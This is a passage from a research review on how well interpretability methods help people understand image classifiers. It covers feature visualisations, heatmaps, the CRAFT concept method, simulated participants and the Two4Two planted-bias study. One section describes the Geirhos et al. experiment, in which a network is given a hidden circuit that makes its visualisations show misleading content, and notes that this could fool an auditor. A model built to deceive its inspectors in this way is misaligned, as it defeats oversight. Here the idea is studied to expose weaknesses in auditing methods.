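On its own, this procedure produces fine-grained patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add constraints. They may blur the image as it develops, or shift and rotate it at every step so that only robust patterns remain. They can also use a second network trained to model real photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear which parts come from the network under study.

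Olah and colleagues argue that optimising an image to activate a unit, unlike collecting the photographs that activate it most, separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it. If the top photographs all show dogs' faces, the unit might respond to the whole face or only to the eyes. An optimised image should contain only what raises the activation. Olah and colleagues also found that a single optimised image can mislead. One seemed to show the top of a dog's head, but generating several different images for the same unit suggested that it responded to the texture of fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, which no single description covers.

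### Which photograph excites the unit?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether optimised images help people predict what a unit responds to. They used GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier. In each trial, participants saw reference images for one unit and then chose which of two new photographs excited it strongly. The two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation, to make the task as easy as possible.

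The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again helped more than synthetic images, and experts and lay people did not differ significantly.

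People may find it easier to match a photograph with other photographs than with a strange synthetic image. If so, the synthetic images might contain just as much information about the unit but be harder to use, which is still a disadvantage in an explanation meant for people.

The scores may be too high, because people can sometimes succeed at this kind of task by elimination, using the weakly activating references to work out what the unit does not respond to. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task on two other networks after replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants still scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other. The baseline may therefore be higher than 50%, but this doesn't obviously favour photographs over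 synthetic images.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

The main argument for optimisation is that it isolates what causes a unit to respond, which the two-photograph task does not test. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test it in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over a different part. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the unit's activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes, and not to the rest of its face, should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

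Five groups of 50 online workers each saw a different kind of reference image, or none.

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in modified forms | 66–67% |
| No people: always choose the copy that leaves the main object uncovered | 63% |

Synthetic images therefore helped a little, but no more than photographs did, and showing both together did not help further. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the workers, so carelessness among the workers does not explain these results.

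The result is evidence against the claim that people learn more about causes from optimised images, but the images may still contain such information. The squares had a fixed size and could cover irrelevant parts of the picture along with the important one. Performance also varied widely between units. One unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black was fairly easy to predict, while accuracy for many others was near chance.

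### Can an optimised image misrepresent the unit?

All these experiments rely on the assumption that the image reflects how the unit works on real photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) challenge this assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*, first published in 2023. They began by building a network in which it is false, adding a small circuit that detects whether an input is a photograph or a synthetic image still being optimised. One altered unit responds to feathers in photographs as before, but during optimisation the circuit switches to a unit for doughnuts, so the resulting picture shows a doughnut. After they altered every unit in the last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

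A company could in principle use this trick to hide something from an auditor, but ordinary networks contain no such circuit, so the researchers also examined an unaltered GoogLeNet. For each class, they compared the activations from the optimised image with those from real photographs in every layer. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations from an optimised image for "cat" were hardly more similar to those from cat photographs than the activations from photographs of unrelated things were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

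Some difference is expected, because photographs of aeroplanes also share a blue sky, which an image that isolates causes should leave out. But an image with recognisable parts of an aeroplane should still activate the middle layers more like a photograph of an aeroplane than one of a pizza. The finding is a serious warning about this method, although it covers only one network, one way of making the images, and units in the last layer.

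The third part of the argument is mathematical. An optimised image shows where a unit's activation is highest, and a second one can show where it is lowest. Suppose the activation runs from 0 to 10. Someone who knows only these two extremes can guess 5 for a new photograph and be wrong by at most 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the extremes can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any unit, another possible unit has the same extremes but behaves very differently in between.

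This describes the worst case. It does not show that trained networks contain such deceptive units, and people in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues did learn something from the images. Much the same objection applies to photographs chosen only from the extremes. The researchers still recommend using optimised images, along with photographs, to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

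In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) made the two-photograph task slightly harder by drawing the test photographs from around the 99th and 1st percentiles of activation instead of the extremes. Accuracy fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. Evidently, knowing what activates a unit most strongly tells people little about its more ordinary behaviour, which a developer would usually need to understand.

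### Newer networks are not easier to understand

The same 2023 study compared nine networks using more than 1,900 online workers. The workers scored around 80% with photographs for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, even though some were far more accurate and two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Photographs helped more than synthetic images across the networks.

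*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports more mixed results, using computed measures checked against human judgements. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, usually scored lower, but so did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks.

Newer architectures also tend to produce less recognisable optimised images. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tried to correct this by adjusting the image until its activations were distributed like those of real reference photographs, instead of making the activation as high as possible. In a study with 58 people, participants rated these images higher than other synthetic images and described them in words closer to the class name. But the references for a class are photographs of that class, so the image may show what the class looks like even where the network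 relies on something else. Comparing descriptions with the class name can't show whether this has happened.

Colin and colleagues changed both the features and the task in their 2026 study. Since single units often respond to several unrelated things, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first network's representation into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps for each feature. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described it in words, so they could not answer by eliminating a wrong option.

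The analysis covered 377 people and six vision transformers. A standard model trained on labelled photographs had a clicking score of 86, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Four models of similar size trained on larger or unlabelled collections scored between 71 and 80. People also agreed less about what these four models' features represented. Features confined to a small part of the image were easier to understand, which may explain why DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, did better than its predecessor DINOv2.

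The researchers found no significant relation between a model's interpretability and its performance, but with only six models they could have missed a fairly strong one. The confidence ratings are more troubling for anyone who hopes such displays will tell people when to trust a model. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, at 3.68 out of 5, yet DINOv2 came last both in the clicking task and in how closely people's descriptions agreed.

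## Where a model looks and what it sees: tests on more than 1,000 people

### Snow behind the wolves

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

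The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that the paper introduced. LIME hides different patches of an image, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The explanation shows the patches that count most towards the answer.

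Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow or the background. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow or the background.

No comparison group just looked at the photographs twice, so some students might have spotted the snow anyway. The classifier was also deliberately bad, so any display that made students suspicious would have looked like a success. A separate experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues partly answers this objection. Online workers compared explanations from two text classifiers to pick the one that would do better on new material. They usually chose correctly, even though the worse classifier scored higher on the standard test.

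A classifier's reliance on snow is also easy to find with a heatmap, because anyone can see the snow when the ground behind the animal is highlighted. The experiment therefore shows that people can use information about which part of an image a classifier relies on, but it can't show whether they also need to know what the classifier detects there.

### Learning to predict the model

Colin and colleagues kept the wolves and huskies, but tested whether people could predict the model's answers instead of asking about trust. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed checks on attention and understanding. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The five examples stayed on screen so that poor memory would not lower the score.

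For each task, the researchers compared eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw different kinds of heatmap during the study phase, and one saw only the images and the model's answers. In the animal tasks, the model was wrong on half the images, so a person who ignored the model and correctly named each animal would score 50%.

No group saw explanations during the test, so no explanation could reveal the answer. Participants had to work out a rule from the explained examples and apply it to new images. This makes the test harder than the survey by Giulivi and colleagues, which displayed an explanation with every question. However, a developer investigating an error has the explanation in front of her. It could help her understand that one image without teaching her a general rule, and this test would miss that benefit.

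The eighth group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, which marked whatever tends to stand out to people in a photograph. Colin and colleagues included these maps because people might study an image more carefully when it comes with any coloured map. This group did slightly worse than the group without explanations on both animal tasks, and slightly better on a task with leaves. The researchers suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but these differences are small and inconsistent across tasks.

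To compare methods, the researchers divide the accuracy of people who studied *K* explained examples by the accuracy of people who studied the same examples without explanations:

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ examples with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after } K \text{ examples without explanations}}$$

They measure this after 5, 10 and 15 examples and combine the results into one Utility score. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. For Grad-CAM on the wolves and huskies, the average is

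$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{77.6}{55.7} + \frac{85.7}{66.2} + \frac{84.1}{62.9}\right) = \frac{1.39 + 1.29 + 1.34}{3} = 1.34$$

People with Grad-CAM therefore made about a third more correct predictions. In percentage points, their average accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 61.6% without explanations.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The model in the wolf task again relied on the background, and the task tested whether people could detect this bias. Grad-CAM helped most. Occlusion (1.22) and SmoothGrad (1.20) also gave statistically significant gains. Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how the output changes, while SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the image.

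For the leaf task, the researchers chose two plant families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape. The model seemed to rely on the veins or the leaf's edge, and the study tested whether lay people could learn this strategy. Without explanations, participants already predicted the model's output correctly 75% of the time. The best heatmaps raised this to about 85%, for a Utility of 1.13.

Different heatmaps did well on the two tasks. The simplest method, which colours each pixel by how strongly a tiny change to it would alter the class score, was among the worst on the wolves (1.06) but tied for the best on the leaves. Grad-CAM's gain on the leaves (1.10) was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the simple map breaks up a large area such as snow into scattered specks, while Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to show a vein. If so, a developer who doesn't know what the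 fault is will have trouble choosing a heatmap. SmoothGrad is the safest choice on this evidence, because it helped significantly on both tasks.

The third task came closest to ordinary debugging. Participants tried to predict whether a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet would classify an image as "kit fox" or "red fox", two classes that the network often confused. None of the six heatmaps helped. Their Utility scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

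### Why heatmaps failed on the foxes

Colin and colleagues first considered whether the fox heatmaps were less faithful to the model. A common way to score faithfulness is to remove pixels in order of their supposed importance and measure how quickly the class score falls. The fox heatmaps scored no worse on this measure than the others. Across the wolf and leaf tasks, the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful to people, and two other faithfulness measures did not predict usefulness any better.

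This is a reason not to choose between methods by such scores alone, but it doesn't mean faithfulness is unimportant. The scores are imperfect because they depend on what replaces the missing pixels, and the comparison covers only six methods on two tasks where explanations helped.

The complexity of the heatmaps did not explain the failure either. The researchers estimated complexity from how well each map compresses as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful for the wolves, but the fox maps were no more complex than the rest.

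The researchers' preferred explanation is that heatmaps fail when people need to know what the model has recognised. The important regions look very different for a wolf in snow and a husky on grass, but a heatmap may highlight similar-looking ears on two foxes. To test this, the researchers cut out the regions that each heatmap marked as most important and computed how visually similar they were between the two classes. With Grad-CAM, the similarity was 0.24 for the wolf task, 0.31 for the leaves and 0.38 for the foxes. Across methods and tasks, greater similarity was associated with lower Utility.

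The researchers suggest that heatmaps may stop helping above some threshold of similarity, but their figures don't fit a single threshold very well. One method, Integrated Gradients, helped people significantly on the leaves, where its regions had a similarity of 0.411, barely above the foxes' range of 0.378 to 0.410. The three tasks also differed in more than visual similarity. The fox network may have had no rule simple enough for people to learn from 15 examples, in which case no explanation would have helped.

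Fel (2024), one of the lead researchers, draws two hypotheses from these results in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*. One is that the problem lies in the model, which suggests training models to reason more like people. The other is that heatmaps leave out what the model perceives.

### How CRAFT shows concepts

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) developed CRAFT to supply this missing information and tested it with the same three tasks. The team included all four researchers from the heatmap study. To explain a class such as "chain saw", CRAFT starts from images that the network assigned to that class, whether or not it was right. It cuts them into crops and records the network's activations for each crop, averaged over all positions, in a table *A* with one row per crop and one column per feature map.

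The method then looks for a small set of patterns that can rebuild the table:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of *W* is a concept, a pattern of activations that recurs across crops. Each row of *U* gives the amount of every concept in one crop. For instance, one crop's activations might be roughly 0.9 times a "saw blade" pattern plus 0.2 times a "tree trunk" pattern. Because no number can be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce patterns that people find meaningful. The researchers used 25 concepts for each class.

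The concepts have no names at this stage, so people have to look at the crops that contain the most of each concept and work out what those crops have in common. For "chain saw", the main concepts seem to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. If the crops for one concept look like a mixture, CRAFT can take the 10% that contain the most of it and repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the separate parts.

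A concept that people recognise may still have no effect on the network's answer. CRAFT therefore ranks concepts by a quantity from statistics called the total Sobol index. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number *M* between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network to get an output *Y*. For concept *i*, the index is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

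The numerator is the average variance in the output when only concept *i* varies and all the others (written ~*i*) stay fixed. If changing the amount of tree trunks doesn't affect the network's output, their index is zero. The index also includes effects that a concept has only in combination with others. When the researchers removed concepts in order of importance, the network's score for the class fell faster with this ranking than with an older one based on gradients.

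The last step locates each concept in a particular photograph. Grad-CAM normally finds which positions raise the score for a class. CRAFT can apply the same calculation to the amount of one concept instead of the class score, which gives a separate heatmap for each concept. This requires a derivative of the factorisation, which CRAFT computes from the conditions that any solution must satisfy.

Their main example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labelled as a shovel. A conventional heatmap does not explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts in CRAFT's explanation were "dirt", common in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear when they shovel snow. This suggests that the network mistook the astronaut's trousers for ski pants. As with the neon sign in the work by Giulivi and colleagues, the explanation is plausible, but the researchers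 do not report correcting the fault.

A separate study with 73 people tested whether the concepts were coherent by asking participants to find the odd one out among five image crops, four of which shared a concept. Lay people succeeded 61% of the time and people working in machine learning 70%, compared with 20% for guessing. After CRAFT split the concepts into finer ones, the figures rose to 67% and 75%, although the increase among the machine learning group could have been due to chance.

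### Better on wolves, no help on foxes

On the three prediction tasks, Fel and colleagues compared CRAFT with published scores for heatmaps and with ACE, an earlier method that groups image segments into concepts. One group of participants saw only the image crops for each concept, without the heatmaps that show where the concept appears.

| Utility score | Wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
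| Heatmaps unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Best of the six heatmaps | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the wolves, people who studied the full version of CRAFT correctly predicted the model's output 94.5% of the time, 12 percentage points more than with Grad-CAM. Concepts alone did about as well as Grad-CAM alone, so most of the advantage seems to come from having both kinds of information. On the leaves, the full version beat the best heatmap by only about one percentage point, and concepts alone did no better than the best heatmaps.

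The comparison is less reliable than a single experiment because the researchers recruited new participants for CRAFT and ACE (22 to 32 per group) but reused the earlier scores for the heatmaps and for people without explanations. They also accepted less experienced workers than the earlier study did. Differences between the two sets of workers could easily explain a gap of one percentage point on the leaves, but hardly one of 12 points on the wolves.

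A later paper, *VisionLogic* (2025), raises more doubt. It tested CRAFT with a similar questionnaire, in which people studied 15 explained examples and then predicted the model's output. In two experiments, with 35 and 25 people in the CRAFT groups, it found no significant difference between CRAFT and either no explanation or an uninformative one. The paper's new method did significantly better than CRAFT in both. Groups this small can miss a moderate benefit, but they should have shown an advantage as large as the one on the wolves if it carried over to other tasks.

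The fox results matter most for the argument that people need to know what a model sees, because the foxes prompted the diagnosis. On the foxes, people who studied CRAFT's concepts correctly predicted the network's output only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people without explanations. CRAFT's largest gain was on the wolves, where a heatmap already revealed most of the answer.

One defence of the diagnosis is that CRAFT did not really show what the network saw in the foxes. A set of crops with fox ears may be no clearer than a heatmap over the ears, because the viewer still has to work out which property the crops share. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to define, and suggest adding captions. This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the practical claim. If it is right, showing concepts helps only when the display isolates the exact property that matters.

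The fox task can't distinguish between these possibilities, because nobody knows what rule the network followed. If there was no simple rule, both heatmaps and concepts were bound to fail. A clearer test would use a network known to follow a rule about a fine detail, so researchers could check whether the explanation showed that detail and whether people understood it.

### Do people know which explanations help them?

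It would be much easier to ask people to rate explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether such ratings are informative, using two neural networks. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates took 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers in all.

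The students first predicted the network's output without explanations, then again after seeing explanations from one of five methods. In half the tests, they predicted its answers to new inputs. In the other half, they saw an input with the network's answer and said whether a change to the input would alter that answer. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did".

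Only two results were clearly positive. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. Explanations that compared an input with a similar stored example raised accuracy by about 10 points on questions about changed inputs, but did not help with new inputs. The researchers think such explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input, a benefit that a test with hidden explanations would miss. Colin and colleagues criticise the design because everyone did the tasks without explanations first, so practice could have produced some of the improvement.

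The ratings did not predict whether a student would answer correctly. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. A display that combined four kinds of explanation received some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy. Hase and Bansal note that they have not shown there is no relation. Their data cannot rule out a gain of five points per step on the scale, which would be useful. Still, ratings alone give a researcher little reason to conclude that an explanation helps people understand a model.

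### Replacing participants with language models

Experiments with people are slow, and comparing dozens of methods on many models would take thousands of participants. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the participants with language models. A language model read a description of a task, such as identifying a person's occupation from a short biography, along with examples of a classifier's answers and the concepts behind them. It then predicted the classifier's answers to new texts, which came without explanations. Running 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset and explanation with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7.

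The kind of factorisation that CRAFT uses came first among the methods for extracting concepts, and it also came first with two other language models. But explanations made no detectable difference when the occupations had their real names. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was inferring the occupation without the explanations. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", explanations produced a clear gain. They state that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods the same way.

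Some of the same researchers later found that both versions of the test can mislead. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only the task description and the class names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour. The models still predicted more than 70% of its answers on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half the texts, so a language model that classified every text correctly would have matched only 50% of its answers. To reach 70%, it had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts are hard for both. Adding explanations changed few of the language models' predictions.

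For a classifier that had to recognise dentists, one method produced a concept with words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", while another produced "Dentistry" and "teeth". A person would presumably find the second list far more informative, but the automated test couldn't distinguish them, because the language model scored 71.2% with either method on the set of occupations that included dentists.

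Replacing the class names with neutral labels creates a different problem, because an explanation can reveal what the labels mean. The researchers invented an explanation that only names the predicted class. It carries no information about how the classifier works, but it reveals that "Class_0" means "surgeon", and the language model can then solve the task by itself. This explanation beat every real method. Hiding explanations during the test did not prevent the leak, because the language model had already learned what the labels meant from the examples.

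These results come from language models with at most 15 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning step by step. More capable models might make better use of explanations, but they would also solve the task better without them. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on harder tasks, including more of the classifier's errors, and comparing against an explanation that only leaks the label.

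Researchers continue to use automated scores as evidence about people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* approximates how useful explanations are to humans by measuring how well a second model predicts the first, because earlier work found the two measures to be correlated. Automated tests could still help narrow a long list of methods before a study with people. Such a study need not be expensive, since Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one task costs about $50.

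## Finding planted biases in a classifier of invented animals

It was unclear from the fox experiments why explanations had failed, because nobody knew what rule the network followed. In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by making their own images. They planted biases in pictures of two invented animals, trained a network on the pictures, and measured which attributes it used. Then they asked people to find those attributes.

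### Peeky and Stretchy

Each animal consists of eight blocks, four in a row for the spine and two at each end for the legs. One pair of legs stays extended. The other pair slides along the spine, inwards for an animal called Peeky and outwards for one called Stretchy. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg positions go up to 0.52 for Peekies and start at 0.48 for Stretchies. In the overlap both animals are equally likely, so a network can do better than guessing there only by using another clue.

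Colour is such a clue. In the overlap, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue, but further away the colour gradually becomes random. The blocks range in shape from cubes to spheres. Clear Peekies mostly have cubic blocks and clear Stretchies round ones, but in the overlap the shape is random. Block shape is therefore correlated with the class but adds no information beyond what the legs provide. The background colour and the animal's posture are unrelated to the class.

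*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) introduced the program that draws these animals, which is named after the arrangement of the blocks. The team wanted to avoid familiar objects because people have their own ideas about how a computer should recognise them. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, for example, some participants reasoned about riding equipment when they looked at photographs of horses. Schuessler's team also tried photographs of faces, but participants' knowledge of human faces influenced their reasoning, as Schuessler (spelled Schüßler) recounts in the 2025 dissertation *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*.

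### Measuring what the network uses

A network may not use a bias that is present in its training images. To check, Sixt and colleagues used the program to make pairs of images that differed in only one attribute, such as colour, and compared the network's scores for them. The network gives each image a single score and classifies the animal as Peeky or Stretchy by the score's sign. Sixt and colleagues counted how often the change flipped the answer and recorded how far the score moved.

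They also checked whether the score moved in a consistent direction. For each attribute, they fitted a straight line that predicts the change in score, $\Delta s$, from the change in the attribute, $\Delta v$, and calculated

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\Delta s_i - a\,\Delta v_i - c)^2}{\sum_i (\Delta s_i - \overline{\Delta s})^2}$$

where *a* and *c* are the slope and intercept of the line. A value of 1 means that the line predicts every change in score perfectly, and 0 means that it predicts nothing.

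| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

The researchers counted leg position, colour and block shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant. Counting block shape as relevant depends on the last column, because bending the animal moved the score slightly more than changing its blocks did, but in no consistent direction. Someone who says the background affects the network's answers is therefore not entirely wrong, although the researchers marked that answer as incorrect.

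### Three displays of fifty images

Each participant saw one of three displays, all with ten rows of five images. The simplest is a grid of ordinary images sorted by the network's score, with columns running from "very certain" of one animal through "unsure" to "very certain" of the other. The viewer looks for features that images within a column share and that differ between columns. Making the grid requires only the network's inputs and outputs.

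The counterfactual display shows how an animal would have to change for the network to give a different answer. Sixt and colleagues used an invertible network, whose layers lose no information, so the whole calculation can run backwards. It turns an image *x* into a latent representation $z = \varphi(x)$ and computes the score as $w^{\top}z + b$. Adding a multiple of *w* to *z* changes the score by a known amount, and the inverse calculation turns the result back into an image:

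$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad \Delta s = \alpha\, w^{\top} w$$

If $w^{\top}w$ were 2, setting α = 3 would raise an image's score from −3 to +3. Each row of the display shows one animal at five stages of such a change.

Perception Visualization needs a separately trained decoder, which might add content of its own. An invertible network needs no decoder because it can produce the new image by running its own operations in reverse. But developers have to design the network to be invertible from the start, since an ordinary network such as ResNet-50 discards information and has no exact inverse.

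The concept display adapts the method in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020), which factorises a network's activations much as CRAFT does. Sixt and colleagues extracted ten concepts from a middle layer and kept the five that correlated most strongly with the score. They gave each concept two rows of example images and highlighted the regions where it appeared.

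### A tie between the grid and the counterfactuals

The participants had academic degrees and were recruited online. They watched three short videos about the animals, machine learning and the display they would use, and had to pass comprehension tests. Then they judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network and wrote a reason for each answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

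A preliminary study that used only the grid showed that the task was hard enough to leave room for other displays to do better. Of the 43 people whose answers the researchers kept, 86% recognised that leg position mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did.

For the main study, the researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They expected counterfactuals to do better than the grid and concepts to do worse. They collected 240 responses and removed 48 because the written reasons were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192.

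| Correct answers | Grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the grid could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). People who used the grid in the preliminary study averaged 73.4%, so the two grid groups differed from each other by twice as much as the counterfactual and grid groups did. The exclusions also favoured counterfactuals, since the researchers removed 18 of the 80 people in that group but only 9 of the 80 who saw the grid. If all the excluded people had scored 50%, both displays would have averaged about 77%.

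But some of the five questions are better tests than others of whether people understood the network. Clear Stretchies mostly have round blocks, so the grid would have shown round blocks on the Stretchy side even if the network had ignored shape. A score of 93.0% on the shape question may only mean that people noticed a pattern in the images. Colour is a better test because it is random among the clear animals, so viewers had to rely more on the network's scores. On colour, people with the grid did little better than guessing, while those with counterfactuals were right 82.3% of the time.

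Participants' written reasons suggest that colour was hard to find because many of them expected a relevant attribute to fit every image. One person with the grid rejected colour because there were blue animals of both kinds, and most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others realised that a network can be more likely to predict "Peeky" for blue animals without calling every blue animal a Peeky. Counterfactuals may make this tendency easier to see because each row shows a single animal whose colour changes with the score.

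The advantages on leg position and colour were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons. The colour result (p = 0.033) in particular needs replicating. Sixt (2024) later described the study as showing "only a partial improvement" over the grid.

### Why the concepts misled people

People with the concept display would have scored higher, at 40%, by calling every attribute irrelevant. Instead, 81% of them said that the background mattered and 68% said that colour did not. The display evidently gave them false ideas about the network.

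One cause is that colour, block shape and posture all occupy the same part of the picture. Highlighting the animal cannot show which of them the classifier uses, and one participant listed "color, shape or rotation" as possible reasons for the same highlight. Grad-CAM has the same weakness with a cat in a laundry basket. Showing ten examples of each concept could have overcome it by letting viewers look for what the examples had in common, but these examples evidently either shared too many other features or had too little in common.

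Thirty-eight participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and every time. One of them argued that if the legs mattered, only the legs and the adjoining part of the spine would be highlighted, whereas "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". This argument is sensible but leads to the wrong answer, because leg position is a relation between distant blocks, and nothing required the network to represent it in the region a person would draw around the legs.

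These reasons better explain why people missed the relevant attributes than why they were wrong about the background. The highlights came from a grid of only 8 by 8 positions, so they may have spilled over the edges of the animals and made the background look important.

### A false alarm about the background

Counterfactuals caused a milder version of the same error. On the background question, people who saw counterfactuals were right 79.0% of the time, compared with 95.8% of the time for people who saw the grid. In their written reasons, 21 people mentioned a change in the background; 12 of them concluded that it was relevant, and another 9 thought it was too slight to matter.

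The background did change slightly in the counterfactuals. Sixt and colleagues trained another network to measure each attribute in an image and applied it to the counterfactuals. On scales from 0 to 1, leg position changed by 0.66 on average over the full range of scores, block shape by 0.62, colour by 0.44 and background by 0.045. The background changed about a tenth as much as the animal's colour, but it fills much of the picture, and some people noticed the change.

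The same measurements show that block shape changed more than colour in the counterfactuals, although colour had much more influence on the network's answers. Perhaps the network had learned that Stretchies usually have round blocks and so drew them that way. Viewers therefore can't judge how important an attribute is by how much it changes, even when the images come from an exact inverse.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual should ideally change only one concept, and not too subtly. The method used here changes everything along *w* at once. Separate rows for legs, colour and shape would follow this advice and might prevent the false alarm.

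### Would the results hold for real images and experts?

Sixt and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their animals would probably also fail on photographs in which features overlap, as race and gender do in pictures of faces. This argument is reasonable for the concepts, but it does not show that the grid would work as well on photographs. Participants had to consider only five attributes, which the researchers had listed. A developer looking at street scenes has no such list, and fifty images may be far too few to reveal one bias among hundreds of possible ones.

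Using lay participants matters less than usual here, because nobody has prior expertise in Peekies and anyone can learn to recognise them in minutes. However, developers know that networks learn tendencies rather than strict rules, so they might have found the colour bias more often whichever display they saw. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports that counterfactuals gave a radiologist slightly more confidence in a network's correct positive findings than heatmaps did, but did not significantly increase confidence in false ones. The study did not ask the radiologist to find a bias.

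The score of 32.2% is weaker evidence against concepts in general than it appears. The five concepts' correlations with the network's score ranged from 0.21 to 0.34, so each concept accounted for only about 4% to 12% of the variation in that score (the correlation squared). Even a viewer who understood all five perfectly would have learned little about the network's answers.

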